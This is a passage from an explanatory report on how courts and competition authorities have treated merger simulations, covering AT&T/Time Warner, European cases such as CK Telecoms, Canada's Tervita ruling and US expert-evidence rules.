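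Shapiro calculated AT&T's gain from a blackout using three main inputs: the share of a rival's subscribers who would leave, the share of those who would go to AT&T, and the profit AT&T would make on each. The model predicted that rival distributors would pay Turner an extra $587 million a year. AT&T would save $352 million, because Turner would no longer charge it a markup for the channels. Shapiro then estimated how much of these changes each company would pass on, and arrived at a net cost to consumers of $286 million for 2016, or about 27 cents per subscriber per month, with larger amounts in later years.

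The predicted harm was the difference between two large amounts, the extra fees and AT&T's savings. If the extra fees had been 40 percent lower, the savings would have fully offset them. Because the calculation multiplies the three inputs, an error of about that size in any one of them could remove most of the predicted harm.

The first input, the long-term loss of subscribers, was the most disputed. Turner's channels had never had a long blackout, so nobody could observe the figure. Shapiro used 9 percent, relying mainly on slides that consultants had prepared for Charter, a cable company that competed with AT&T. An earlier version of the slides had predicted a loss of 5 percent of existing subscribers and 6 percent of prospective ones. After meeting with Charter, the consultants raised these figures to 9 and 10 percent, but only for Turner.

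Shapiro had not known about the change when he first relied on the slides. He testified that using the original figure for existing subscribers would lower his estimate only from 9 to 8.5 percent. He later conceded that this was a mistake, because the consultants had changed both figures. The original slides implied a loss of 5 or 6 percent, and using that figure would have largely eliminated the net increase in distributors' costs.

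His other evidence also implied higher subscriber losses than companies had reported from real blackouts. He estimated that the cable company Suddenlink had lost 9.4 percent of its subscribers after dropping the channels of another programmer, Viacom. Suddenlink had reported 2 to 2.5 percent, while AT&T's economist, Dennis Carlton, calculated 4.8 percent after allowing for the general decline in cable subscriptions. A survey by another government expert suggested that a distributor would lose about 8 percent of its subscribers in a single month without Turner. When Cable ONE briefly went without Turner, it lost just over 1 percent.

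Testimony at the trial showed how far the prediction moved when the economists changed one thing at a time:

| Change to Shapiro's model | Effect on consumers, per subscriber per month |
|---|---|
| None | 27 cents more |
| AT&T's profit figures from 2017, not 2016 | about 13 cents more |
| One large distributor's existing contract included | about 5 cents more |
| 20% of departing subscribers give up pay television, not 10% | 6 cents less |

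The contracts were a different kind of problem from those in the other rows. Turner had long-term agreements with nearly all its distributors that would limit its ability to raise fees until about 2021. Shapiro left them out on purpose, to measure how the merger would change the companies' incentives after the contracts expired. That was a reasonable aim, but he agreed that the increases he calculated for 2016 and 2017 therefore could not happen, and that the industry in 2021 was harder to predict.

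The model also left out an offer that Turner made a week after the government sued. Turner wrote to about 1,000 distributors, promising for seven years to accept arbitration if they could not agree on a fee. Each side would propose a fee, the arbitrator would choose one of the two, and the channels would stay on the air in the meantime. The contents page of Shapiro's expert report, published by the Department of Justice, lists a section arguing that arbitration would not eliminate the incentives the merger created. But he had not included the offer in his model, and he acknowledged that doing so would take "a completely different model".

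Carlton had studied what happened when other programmers and distributors combined or separated. He looked at Comcast's merger with NBC Universal in 2011 and at two companies that had split up in 2008 and 2009, and found no statistically significant effect on channel prices. The government objected that Comcast was a regional company, that some of the data were poor, and that regulators had attached conditions to the earlier deals. The last objection is serious, because prices might have stayed down only because of the conditions. The judge answered that Turner's arbitration offer was similar to the Comcast conditions. A study can also fail to find a significant effect because its data are too noisy. But the government offered no comparable study of its own.

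Judge Richard Leon accepted most of AT&T's criticisms and allowed the merger. He compared the model unfavorably with a Rube Goldberg machine, which could at least complete a simple task, and found no adequate basis for concluding that the merger would raise distributors' costs at all.

### The appeal and the economists' criticism

The following year, three judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the result but criticized some of the reasoning (*United States of America v. AT&T, Inc., et al*, 2019). They could overturn Leon's findings of fact only if these were clearly wrong, so they did not have to decide whether they themselves would have believed Shapiro.

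The appeal judges agreed that Leon had made "some problematic statements". He had stressed that Turner would never go through with a long blackout. That alone doesn't rule out an effect on prices, because in bargaining theory a threat can affect the price even if nobody carries it out. The judges read him as making a narrower point, that the merger would change the cost of a blackout too little to matter. Time Warner's chief executive had compared the change to being hit by a 950-pound weight instead of a 1,000-pound one.

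Leon had also written that the divisions of a merged company might each maximize their own revenue. This seems to conflict with the antitrust principle that a company's divisions pursue the profit of the whole. The appeal judges found it "troubling" that he had not cited the leading Supreme Court case, though they thought his reasoning could be reconciled with it. They also noted that he had treated all of AT&T's roughly $350 million in savings as going to customers. They considered this error harmless because he had found no price increase for the savings to offset.

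The appeals court upheld the trial judge's decision to reject the model, but did not defend his findings on each input. It wrote that, whatever mistakes he had made on the inputs, the model left out the long-term contracts and the arbitration offer. Those omissions, together with growing competition in the industry, were enough to support his decision.

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit also said that the government does not have to quantify a price increase to win a merger case. A vertical merger can reduce quality or innovation, and in 1972 the Supreme Court upheld a challenge to Ford's purchase of a spark plug business without any estimate of a price increase. In the case before the D.C. Circuit, however, the government had argued only about prices. Its lawyers had told Leon that it would be perverse to penalize them for offering a calculation the law did not require, but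 the rulings did little to reassure them. A party does not have to offer a simulation, but if it does, it will have to defend the inputs, and any mistakes that are exposed may make the rest of its case look weaker.

*The AT&T/Time Warner Merger* (Salop 2018), published before the appeal was decided, is one of the harsher criticisms of Leon's ruling by an economist. It compares blackouts to strikes. Many union negotiations end without the threatened strike, but the threat still affects the wage. Turner could credibly threaten to keep delaying an agreement a little longer, without threatening a permanent blackout.

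Salop also thought it dangerous to accept that a company's divisions would ignore each other's profits. On that reasoning, Coca-Cola and Pepsi could defend a merger by promising to run the two brands separately. He noted that Leon accepted AT&T's savings, which depend on Turner and DirecTV acting in their joint interest, but doubted that they would do so to raise the fees rivals pay. The appeal judges later answered that a merged company can stop charging itself a markup even if it cannot get higher prices from anyone else.

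Salop also objected that Leon had kept the economists' reports out of the record and limited Shapiro's main testimony to two and a half hours, which Salop thought might explain Leon's errors. He suggested that confirmation bias might then have affected how Leon read the other evidence. Salop disclosed that he had earlier advised a third party worried about the merger. He chose not to analyze the disputed inputs, so even if he is right that Leon misunderstood the theory, his critique adds no support for the 9 percent figure.

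### Later cases

In 2020, Judge Victor Marrero allowed T-Mobile to buy Sprint, over the objections of a group of states. Each side's economists had made elaborate predictions about prices, and Marrero concluded that these more or less cancelled each other out. He relied more on his impression of the executives who testified and on the companies' past behavior.

Two years later, Judge Florence Pan stopped Penguin Random House from buying Simon & Schuster, another publisher. The merger would have harmed authors by lowering their advances. The government's economist used an auction model, but Pan could base her decision on the publishers' large combined share of the market for expected bestsellers and on evidence that they bid against each other for books.

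The 2023 case over Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard was much more like AT&T's. The FTC feared that Microsoft would keep the game *Call of Duty* off Sony's PlayStation, and its economist, Robin Lee, modeled whether this would be profitable. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley found that the evidence did not support an important input, the share of players who would switch to Microsoft's console. Lee also had not accounted for the agreements Microsoft had signed to supply the game to other companies. Corley refused to halt the deal.

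### What the accepted simulation had in its favour

Warren-Boulton's simulation was no more realistic than the other two that the Justice Department took to trial. It was arguably the simplest, and the defence found many omissions. But when he replaced one source of diversion ratios with another, the prediction for TaxACT fell only from 12.2 to 10.5 percent. In the AT&T case, changing a single input could turn the predicted harm into a benefit. McAfee had also tried several assumptions, and his predictions varied widely, but all of them used the market shares that Walker rejected.

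Howell could also check the simulation's direction against the companies' own documents. Leon, too, had evidence that supported the simulation's direction. Rival distributors testified that the merger would give Turner more leverage, and AT&T and DirecTV had once told regulators that such mergers could raise prices. But he gave this evidence little weight, and found Carlton's study and the testimony of experienced negotiators more convincing. In all three cases, the judge's view of the simulation matched his or her view of the other evidence, so it is hard to know whether a simulation has ever changed the outcome of an American merger trial.

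The cases also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one difference. H&R Block was the only one in which the government had both a simulation that survived small changes and a presumption of harm from high market shares. It was also a merger of competitors, which courts know well, while AT&T's was a vertical merger with few modern precedents. Different judges heard the cases, and another judge might have given Shapiro's model more weight or Warren-Boulton's less.

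Mergers that go to trial are also an unrepresentative sample. Companies often abandon a deal or agree to sell some brands, as the bakers Interstate and Continental did, before a judge sees the economic evidence. If a simulation convinces the companies to settle or an agency to drop its case, no court will write an opinion about it. Judges may therefore see a disproportionate share of simulations that reasonable economists dispute.

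A simulation's prediction may still have been right even if a judge rejected it. Oracle and AT&T both completed their purchases, so researchers can at least ask what happened to prices afterwards.

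## How have authorities and courts outside the United States treated them?

Because the European Commission decides merger cases itself, it can order a simulation, hear what the companies' economists think of it, and decide how much weight to give it. In an early case, the Commission ordered a simulation that supported its concerns but chose not to rely on the results.

### Volvo and Scania

In 1999, Volvo proposed to buy Scania, its Swedish rival in trucks and buses. The European Commission asked two academic economists, Marc Ivaldi and Frank Verboven, to predict the effect on truck prices. According to Budzinski and Ruhmer, the two economists used 1997 and 1998 data on the list prices and horsepower of two types of truck from seven manufacturers in 16 countries. They chose a nested logit model, which sorts products into groups. In this model, a buyer who gives up one long-haul tractor truck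 is more likely to choose another tractor than a rigid truck, which carries its load on its own frame. Within each group, buyers still divide in proportion to market share, as in simple logit.

The model predicted that Volvo and Scania would raise prices in Scandinavia and Ireland by roughly 10 to 23 percent for rigid trucks and 7 to 13 percent for tractors. A 5 percent saving in marginal cost would not have left buyers in the Nordic countries better off.

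Volvo hired Jerry Hausman and Gregory Leonard, two of the economists who had developed merger simulation in the 1990s. They objected mainly to the study's data. It used list prices, which are a poor record of what truck buyers pay because buyers negotiate discounts and add optional features, and it had only two observations of each model in each country. Another critic also said that nobody paid the prices in the study or bought the trucks it priced.

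Such errors can make the model predict too large a price rise. If list prices move when real prices don't, sales will seem to respond weakly to price, and the model will underestimate how many buyers a price rise would drive away. Hausman and Leonard's own tests also suggested that demand differed considerably between groups of countries and that the model's switching pattern did not fit the data. Ivaldi and Verboven disputed the critique, and the two sides were still arguing in print in 2005. The Commission's legal deadline had left Ivaldi and Verboven little time for sensitivity analysis.

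In its 2000 decision, the Commission declined to rely on the study "given the novelty of the approach and the level of disagreement", although it thought such studies could be a valuable supplement to its usual methods. It still blocked the merger between the two companies, which had combined market shares of 49 to 91 percent in Sweden, Finland, Norway, Denmark and Ireland.

The Commission treated the economists' disagreement as enough reason not to rely on the simulation, without finding that Hausman and Leonard were right. This rule favors companies, since most can find an economist who disagrees with the authority's economist. The Commission could set the simulation aside in this case because the market shares were so high.

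### Books and electricity

The Commission was more confident a few years later, when the media group Lagardère wanted to buy the French publisher VUP. Ivaldi again used nested logit, this time with Jérôme Foncel. The model predicted that the merging companies' books would cost 4.84 percent more, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 3.74 to 5.45 percent. Most of the increase came from paperbacks.

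The companies objected that the model ignored the chain between publisher and reader and misrepresented how the trade sets book prices. The Commission rejected these objections as unfounded. It cited the study in its decision and called it "particularly robust", pointing to the large number of observations, the stability of the estimates, the statistical tests and the confidence interval. The Commission cleared the merger after the companies agreed to sell a large part of the business.

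The two studies used the same kind of model and had an author in common, so better data probably accounts for much of the difference. A market research institute had supplied figures on book prices and sales. But the qualities the Commission praised mostly concern statistical precision. A confidence interval shows how much the answer might vary because the sample is limited, but not how much it would change if publishers set prices differently. In the glue example, even perfect data would still leave a choice between 6 and 33 percent.

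A Dutch court was much less trusting. In 2003, the energy company Nuon wanted to buy Reliant Energy Europe, one of the Netherlands' main electricity generators. The Dutch competition authority, the NMa, had two simulations from outside consultants. The first was a Cournot model of generators in four countries, which predicted an average price rise of 5.9 percent. But with realistic assumptions about demand, the model also put current prices well above what customers were paying. Its defenders suggested that generators might be holding prices down for fear of regulation.

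The second simulation, by Frontier Economics, covered only Dutch generators. It assumed that each generator offered electricity at its marginal cost multiplied by a fixed markup, chosen by the generator from a short list of values between 1 and 15. This model had many equilibria, so it produced a range of possible prices both before and after the merger. The lowest price hardly changed and the highest rose a good deal. The NMa also looked at the median, which rose by about 13 percent. When the consultants used a more realistic assumption about how industrial customers respond to prices, the increase fell to about the level in the Cournot model.

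The NMa treated these results as evidence that the merger would strengthen a dominant position, and approved it only on condition that the companies gave up some assets. Nuon went to court. Its consultants, NERA, were not allowed to see the Frontier model, so they built a copy from the published description and found that the results depended on the gaps between the listed markups. In the model, a generator charging three times its cost might be able to drop to twice its cost, but not to 2.9 times. Real competitors can undercut each other slightly, and many of the high-price equilibria existed only because the model did not allow this.

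NERA also objected to the use of the median. Suppose, with invented numbers, that prices could settle anywhere from €30 to €60 before the merger and from €30 to €70 after it. The top of the range is higher, but the price could still fall from €60 to €40. NERA argued that a price rise was certain only if the lowest price after the merger was above the highest price before it. Few mergers could meet that test, and NERA was working for Nuon. But nobody had given a reason to expect the market to settle at the median, and NERA's point about the markups holds whichever price is used.

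The Rotterdam court annulled the NMa's decision. It dismissed the simulations' results as unreliable and the interpretation of them as arbitrary, even though the two models by then more or less agreed on the size of the price rise. The NMa's conditions ended when the court rejected the models, whereas the Commission's decision on Volvo did not depend on its simulation.

### Three and O2

The largest European dispute about predicted prices began in 2015, when the owner of the mobile network Three tried to buy O2. The UK had four mobile networks, and the merger would have left three. The General Court's *CK Telecoms UK Investments v Commission* (2020) puts the market shares at 30 to 40 percent for EE, 20 to 30 percent for O2, and 10 to 20 percent each for Vodafone and Three. The merged company would have been the largest network, with 30 to 40 percent of subscribers, but not a dominant one.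 Lawyers call this a "gap case", and EU law allows the Commission to block such a merger if it would significantly impede effective competition.

The Commission prohibited the merger in May 2016. It expected higher prices and less choice for consumers, weaker investment in networks, and worse terms for companies such as Tesco Mobile that rent capacity from the networks. It estimated the effect on prices with a calibrated merger simulation and simpler tests based on margins and diversion ratios, according to Copenhagen Economics' *CK Telecom Judgement*. The companies claimed that the merger would bring savings, but the Commission found that it could not verify these savings, that they did not depend on the merger, and that consumers were unlikely to benefit from them.

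In 2020 the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, annulled the prohibition. It required the Commission to show a "strong probability" of harm. The law firm VBB's *CK Telecoms* (2023) places this standard above "more likely than not" but below "beyond a reasonable doubt". The court expected the quantitative analysis to consider all the relevant factors, and concluded that the analysis did not show with high enough probability that prices would rise significantly.

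One of the court's reasons was that the predicted rise was smaller than those the Commission had predicted for mobile mergers it had cleared in Ireland and Germany. Another was that the Commission had left out "standard efficiencies", the savings the court thought any merger would bring.

The General Court was responding to a real problem. A simulation that leaves out cost savings always predicts some price rise, so that prediction alone cannot be enough to condemn a merger. Joseph Farrell and Carl Shapiro had proposed a similar remedy in 2010, suggesting that an authority using upward pricing pressure as a first screen should subtract a standard allowance for cost savings.

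The glue example shows what such an allowance does. Suppose the authority assumes that every merger cuts marginal cost by a tenth, here fifty cents a tube. For a diversion ratio D, the upward pricing pressure is then

D × $5 − $0.50

With a diversion ratio of 0.2, this is still fifty cents, so the merger needs a closer look. At 0.1, it is zero. Without the allowance, even a ratio of 0.01 would count against the merger.

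An authority can also set a threshold for the predicted pressure on prices. In 2019, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviewed the proposed merger of the supermarkets Sainsbury's and Asda, and found a problem in every local market where the gross upward pricing pressure index was above 2.75 percent. The glue brands, at 10 percent, would be far above that threshold. Copenhagen Economics notes that European authorities have used different thresholds, which suggests that economic theory does not supply one.

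### The Court of Justice's reversal

The Commission appealed, and in July 2023 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, set the judgment aside. It held that the Commission needs only a "sufficiently cogent and consistent body of evidence" that harm is more likely than not. The same standard applies when the Commission approves a merger, and it is no higher when the theory of harm is complicated. The court reasoned that a very high standard would be inappropriate because predictions about markets are inherently uncertain.

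It also rejected the comparison with earlier mergers in Ireland and Germany. According to White & Case's *EU Court of Justice in CK Telecoms sides with the European Commission's...*, it did so because past decisions do not bind the Commission and because the companies in those cases had offered remedies that met the Commission's concerns. Companies therefore cannot rely on the size of a price rise that the Commission once allowed to get a later merger approved.

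On efficiencies, the court left it to the companies to prove any savings they wanted the Commission to count. A merger might bring savings, but that does not mean all mergers do. If the Commission had to assume savings in every case, the companies would no longer need to prove them.

Putting the burden of proving savings on the companies makes sense, since they know their own costs best, but it leaves the General Court's problem unsolved. Copenhagen Economics points out that without a standard allowance or a threshold, any predicted rise could be enough to raise a concern unless the companies prove savings, and that authorities have rarely accepted such proof. The Court of Justice did require an overall assessment of the evidence, so a small predicted rise should not decide a case by itself, but companies cannot know in advance what will count as small.

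The Court of Justice found that the lower court had made legal errors and sent the case back, but it did not rule that the simulation was accurate. The deal had ended long before. O2 had merged with Virgin Media in 2021, and a month before the judgment Three had agreed to merge with Vodafone, which would also take the UK from four networks to three. The CMA, which has handled such cases since Britain left the EU, cleared that merger in December 2024 after the companies promised to invest in their network and limit some prices for a time. Because Three and O2 never merged, nobody can check the Commission's prediction against the prices the merged company would have charged.

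### The guidelines of 2026

The European Commission wrote the Court of Justice's ruling into its new draft merger guidelines. The Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE sulle concentrazioni fra imprese* (2026), an Italian website's copy of the English draft of 30 April, has one paragraph on merger simulation and pricing pressure tools. The Commission may use them if it has good enough data, and it considers the results "a complementary piece of evidence" to weigh with all the other evidence. According to a footnote, the Commission will not include savings that the companies have failed to demonstrate.

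Other passages limit how much can depend on a simulation. The Commission does not have to quantify the harm to consumers in every case. It does not rank quantitative evidence above or below other kinds, such as company documents. When economists disagree, it has some discretion over whose analysis to prefer, and it tries to support its choice with documents and statements from other companies. The Commission is more confident here than in Volvo, where it treated disagreement as a reason to put the study aside.

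The draft also makes clear that "more likely than not" applies to the overall conclusion, not to each fact behind it. This matters when a prediction has several steps. If harm requires three independent events, each with a probability of 75 percent, then each event is more likely than not, but the chance of all three is about 42 percent.

Oxera, a consultancy, welcomed much of the draft in *European Commission Draft Merger Guidelines under EUMR 139/2004* (2026) but wanted more about the tools. The draft names merger simulation without explaining what data it needs, what it assumes or how much weight its results deserve as evidence. It also doesn't explain how the various measures of pricing pressure relate to one another. Oxera added that the discussion mostly assumes firms post prices and says too little about markets where they negotiate. Oxera sells this kind of analysis and was carrying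 out a study for the Commission at the time, but readers can easily check its criticism against the draft's single paragraph on the subject.

Oxera also asked how to combine the probability of an effect with its size. Suppose a merger has a 40 percent chance of raising prices by 20 percent and a 60 percent chance of lowering them by 2 percent. A literal reading of the test would allow the merger because a price rise is less likely than not, even though prices would rise by 6.8 percent on average. Oxera recommended using this kind of average for both harms and benefits, and noted that the draft already did something similar for benefits. AI regulators face the same question in a more extreme form, because some of the harms they worry about are improbable but very large.

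The Commission announced the final guidelines on 7 December 2026. The EUbusiness list of main changes covers innovation, sustainability, and how the Commission will assess savings and other benefits. It does not mention merger simulation.

### Canada's demand for numbers

The European Commission may choose whether to quantify harm, but for some years Canada's competition authority largely had to. In *Tervita* (2015), the Supreme Court of Canada considered a merger in northern British Columbia. Tervita owned the region's only two working hazardous waste landfills and had bought a company with a permit for a third. The Competition Tribunal, a specialized court, found that prices would have been at least 10 percent lower without the merger. It ordered Tervita to sell the third site.

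Canadian law then had an unusual defence. Companies could keep a harmful merger if its efficiency gains were greater than, and offset, the harm to competition. The Commissioner of Competition, who brings merger cases before the Tribunal, had to prove the harm side of this comparison. Much of it was deadweight loss, the value of the purchases that customers give up because the price is higher. It is approximately

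½ × elasticity × (price difference)² × sales

with the price difference as a fraction of the price. Suppose annual sales are $10 million and the price difference is 10 percent. If the elasticity is 0.5, the loss is $25,000 a year. If it is 2, the loss is $100,000. The Commissioner had evidence on the price difference but had not estimated the elasticity, so the Tribunal could not calculate the loss.

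The Supreme Court of Canada held that the Commissioner had to quantify any effect that could be quantified. She had not quantified the deadweight loss, so the court gave it a weight of zero. Tervita had proved only small savings in overhead costs, but these outweighed a loss counted as zero, and the court allowed the merger.

The majority worried that companies could not answer a case unless the harm was quantified, and that a tribunal weighing an unquantified harm would have to rely on its own impressions. These concerns are fair, but the Tribunal had found that the merger would keep prices higher, so zero was almost certainly the wrong figure for the harm. A rough range based on several plausible elasticities would have been more accurate.

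Canada's Parliament abolished the efficiencies defence in December 2023, which ended the comparison that had made the missing figure so damaging. In 2024 it added a presumption that a merger is harmful if it raises concentration above certain levels. The companies must rebut this presumption, so the Commissioner can now begin with market shares, much as the American agencies do.

### Deciding first, or winning a trial

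The US Justice Department and the European Commission both simulated Oracle's purchase of PeopleSoft. The Commission's economists used a sealed-bid auction, in which sellers don't see each other's offers, and predicted price rises of roughly 7 to 30 percent. Both models included only Oracle, PeopleSoft and SAP as sellers. The Commission later concluded that smaller sellers also mattered, dropped the simulation and cleared the merger. Shortly before, the American judge had rejected the Justice Department's model for much the same reason.

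Budzinski and Ruhmer found it surprising that neither side reran the model with the missing sellers added. One suggestion is that the Commission ran out of time or did not want to contradict the American ruling. According to another account, a Commission economist said that a larger model would have given inconsistent results. Whatever the reason, the Commission could change its mind about its own evidence before it decided, whereas the Justice Department had already based its case on a simulation and had to defend it in open court.

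American and EU judges also defer to different bodies. In the AT&T case, the American appeal judges deferred to the trial judge's findings, which protected his decision to reject the government's model. EU judges defer to the Commission on economic matters, checking that it got the facts right and made no obvious errors of assessment, so a simulation is more likely to survive review. They can still examine how the Commission interpreted economic data. In CK Telecoms, the Commission argued that the General Court had neither the power nor the expertise to depart from the economic definitions in the Commission's guidelines, and the Court of Justice disagreed.

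Review after the decision also takes time. In an American trial, the companies can contest a simulation while the deal can still go ahead, but in Europe a prohibition takes effect before a court reviews it. Three's owner won in the General Court in 2020, four years after the Commission had blocked its purchase of O2.

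## What robustness and transparency have agencies and courts demanded?

In the Oracle, H&R Block and AT&T trials, the judges heard the government's simulation and then decided how much weight to give it. An American judge can also refuse to hear a simulation. Under the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023), a party calling an expert must show the judge that the testimony more likely than not will help decide the case and meets the rule's conditions on data and method. Federal judges must apply this rule, but most other demands on merger simulations come from agency guidance, which courts need not follow, or from economists' proposals, which have no legal force.

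### The judge as gatekeeper

The rule on expert testimony took its present shape from three Supreme Court cases, none of them about mergers. In *Daubert* (1993), two families blamed a morning-sickness drug for their children's birth defects. The court told trial judges to act as gatekeepers for scientific testimony and suggested they consider whether the method can be or has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, how often it is wrong, whether any standards control its use, and whether scientists in the field generally accept it.

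In *Joiner* (1997), an electrician with lung cancer had worked around toxic chemicals called PCBs, and his experts relied partly on studies of infant mice given massive doses. According to *General Elec. Co. v. Joiner*, a summary of the decision in the environmental law journal ELR, the trial judge could reject the studies because they were so unlike the facts of the case. The Supreme Court wrote that there may be "simply too great an analytical gap" between an expert's data and opinion. In *Kumho Tire Company, Ltd. v. Carmichael* (1999), a case about a tire blowout, the Court extended the judge's role in screening expert testimony to every kind of expert, including economists.

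Merger simulation does well on some of the *Daubert* questions, since economists have published a great deal about the models and generally accept them. It does badly on the error rate. Werden conceded in a 2004 presentation that nobody knew how accurate simulations were, but added that the same was true of every alternative. A judge who insisted on a known error rate would therefore have had to exclude all predictions of a merger's effect on prices.

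The federal judiciary wrote the *Daubert* approach into Rule 702 in 2000, but many judges did not follow the new text. When an expert had too little data or had misapplied a method, judges often called this a question of weight and let the jury hear the testimony. In *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024), Daniel Capra, a law professor and longtime reporter to the committee that drafts the rules, describes how the committee responded. It added the words "more likely than not" to the rule, and its official note called the lenient rulings incorrect.

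The other change in 2023 concerned experts who claim more than their methods can support. Capra had found overstatement by forensic experts in about a quarter of reported federal criminal cases, and he proposed an explicit ban. The Justice Department opposed it, and others feared disputes over single words such as "definitely". The committee instead required that an expert's opinion reflect a reliable application of the method. Experts have an incentive to overstate. In a survey that Capra cites, 84 percent of lawyers said they considered how adamantly an expert supported their side when choosing one. An economist whose model supports a price rise of 3 to 15 percent should not tell the court that prices will rise by 8.3 percent.

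Under the rule, an expert's opinion has to be reliable but not necessarily correct, according to the committee's notes in the U.S. Code. In 2000 the committee observed that judges rarely excluded experts. But the notes also quote an appeals court's view that any unreliable step makes the whole testimony inadmissible, which is a demanding test for a calculation with many steps.

Judges usually decide merger cases without a jury, so a judge who might exclude a simulation under Rule 702 has to learn about it anyway. This probably makes exclusion less useful than in a jury trial. The FTC's economists still have to be ready for a Rule 702 challenge in every case that goes to trial because, according to Law360's *FTC's Ferguson* (2026), the agency now challenges mergers exclusively in federal court.

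### A model that ignored the facts

The Eighth Circuit's *Concord Boat Corporation v. Brunswick Corporation* (2000) is the leading example of a respectable economic model failing this test. The case was a claim for damages, but the expert used a model that is also used in merger simulation.

Brunswick made engines for motor boats. From 1984 it gave boat builders a discount of up to 3 percent if they bought at least 80 percent of their engines from it, and in 1986 it bought two of the largest builders. Other builders sued in 1995, claiming that Brunswick had gained a monopoly and overcharged them. Their economist, Robert Hall of Stanford, used the Cournot model to estimate that Brunswick and one rival would each have had half of a more competitive market. His formula then calculated an overcharge whenever Brunswick's share was above 50 percent, whatever price it actually charged. The jury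 awarded the builders $44 million, using Hall's figures for each builder, and the trial judge tripled the award as the law required.

The 50 percent came from Hall's assumption that a rival's engine would be just as good as Brunswick's. In the Cournot model, two firms with the same costs and equally good products always split the market evenly. If one has an advantage, it sells more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the price in dollars is 10 minus the total number of units sold. A firm with a unit cost of c₁, facing a rival with a unit cost of c₂, then sells

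q₁ = (10 − 2c₁ + c₂) / 3

If both firms' costs are $3, they sell the same amount. If the rival's cost is $5, the first firm sells three units and the rival sells one, so the first firm has 75 percent of the market without any discounts or acquisitions.

Brunswick had reached 75 percent by 1983, before it did any of the things the builders complained about. Hall's formula would have produced an overcharge for that year too. Hall also left out events that both sides agreed were unrelated to the discounts. In 1985 a competitor, OMC, launched an engine called the Cobra, and Brunswick's share fell to about half. OMC later had to recall the engine, and Brunswick recovered. In 1993 a badly handled joint venture between OMC and Volvo gave Brunswick up to ten more percentage points. Hall admitted he could have included such events, but said his framework had no "slot" for year-by-year details.

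The fall in Brunswick's market share to about 50 percent gives Hall's benchmark some support, because it shows that the share could drop that far. But the fall happened while the discounts were in force, which makes it harder to argue that they kept competitors out. Some boat builders also bought all their engines from Brunswick, although buying 80 percent would have earned them the full discount. The Eighth Circuit thought customers paying monopoly prices were unlikely to do this.

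Because nobody had challenged the Cournot model itself, the trial judge treated the objections as complaints about how Hall had applied it and let the jury decide how much weight to give his opinion. The appeals court overturned the award, ruling that the jury should not have heard the opinion at all. Werden and colleagues concluded that, in merger cases too, a sound method can give badly wrong results if it does not fit the facts. They suggested that a properly calibrated model might have attributed only sales above a 75 percent share to Brunswick's conduct.

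### Justify it or vary it

In early 2004, when no court had yet applied the *Daubert* test to a merger simulation, Werden and colleagues proposed a standard for such simulations. The economist would have to justify "every modeling choice in a merger simulation apt to matter significantly", or show how other choices would change the result. They wanted the same standard to apply to an agency's internal analysis and to evidence at trial. Two of the three worked for the American agencies, but they did not write on the agencies' behalf, and their proposal never became a rule.

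It asks for something different at each step of a simulation:

| Choice | What the economist should provide |
|---|---|
| Firms maximize profits | Nothing more, since economists accept this as a starting point |
| Bertrand or another model of competition | Evidence that it explains past prices and margins |
| Elasticities | Estimates, with results for a range of plausible values |
| How retailers set prices | Evidence from the industry |
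| Demand form | A conservative choice, or results for several forms |

The model of competition needs the strongest justification, according to the paper, because a sensitivity analysis is unlikely to help much with it. The model should explain the past in broad terms. A model of the glue market need not explain why a tube was on sale one week in May, but it must explain the average price over a year. The paper also advises economists against seeking a perfect fit, because a model that includes every detail of an industry may need data that nobody has and may give no clear prediction.

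One way to test a Bertrand model is to compare the costs it implies with the firms' accounts. The article presents this test as very important, but according to a footnote, its three authors disagreed about what comparing predicted and actual margins shows and how much it matters. Accounts can be a poor guide to marginal cost. If a factory is at full capacity, for example, the true cost of another tube of glue includes the profit on what it could have made instead. An economist could therefore dismiss a mismatch too easily, or a critic could exaggerate its importance.

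The proposed solution for demand is the conservative choice already described, in which each side uses the demand form least favourable to its case. *Merger Simulation Disciplined by Daubert, II* (Froeb, 2004) extended this approach to other important assumptions that nobody can test. The approach is persuasive when the result still holds under the conservative assumptions, as Warren-Boulton's did in the H&R Block case. But if an agency makes five conservative choices and finds no harm, it has learned very little, because the true effect could be much larger than the calculated one.

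Werden and colleagues illustrated sensitivity analysis with the proposed merger of WorldCom and Sprint, which the Justice Department sued to stop in 2000. The two were the second and third largest American long-distance telephone companies. Several economists had difficulty estimating the demand elasticities because the price data obscured a confusing mixture of calling plans, and many customers were slow to respond to new offers or knew little about them.

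The paper therefore plots the predicted price rise for many combinations of two elasticities. The elasticity for long-distance calls as a whole ranges from 0.5 to 1.5 (ignoring the minus sign), and the elasticity for WorldCom alone ranges from 1.25 to 4. The plot's contour lines run from an average rise of 0.4 percent to 1.2 percent. A judge can see from the plot that uncertainty about these two elasticities could change the predicted price rise threefold.

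The plot could still mislead a hurried reader. It shows the average price rise across all telephone companies, and the authors note that the merged company's own prices would rise by substantially more. If the merging companies had a quarter of all sales and only they raised their prices, an average rise of 1 percent would mean a 4 percent rise for their customers. The plot is also based throughout on the assumption that customers who leave one company divide among the others by market share. The authors called this potentially unrealistic and warned that the merged company's prices could rise much more if customers saw WorldCom and Sprint as particularly close substitutes. So a sensitivity analysis can test two inputs thoroughly and still omit a third that may matter more.

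Froeb, then the FTC's chief economist, advised practitioners that simulation "is never the answer" and must fit with all the other evidence. He also asked whether having some number is better than having none. An agency might need a simulation just to defend itself, since it is hard to criticize the other side's model without reproducing it.

### Screening and proof

Werden and colleagues made an exception for early screening, when an agency decides which mergers to examine more closely. A simple simulation needs little data, and they saw no need to hold it to their full standards because nobody gives its predictions much weight at that stage.

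Later research gives some support to rough screens. Economists at the Department of Justice tested upward pricing pressure on artificial mergers. It predicted price rises quite accurately under many common forms of demand, but underpredicted them when demand was more sharply curved. Its errors were not systematically larger than those of a full simulation that assumed the wrong form of demand. An FTC economist has also shown that agencies can calculate the GUPPI without price data, using only the merging firms' revenues, margins and revenue diversion ratios (Koh 2024).

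In *Merger Simulation in an Administrative Context*, Baker argued that the agencies should use the GUPPI to choose which mergers of consumer brands to investigate in depth, and that courts should accept such simple simulations as a basis for presuming harm. He thought this would give clearer guidance to companies and to judges, who may know little about competition economics. Hovenkamp and Shapiro defend presumptions more generally, because the government must make its case before the merger happens and considerable uncertainty is normal.

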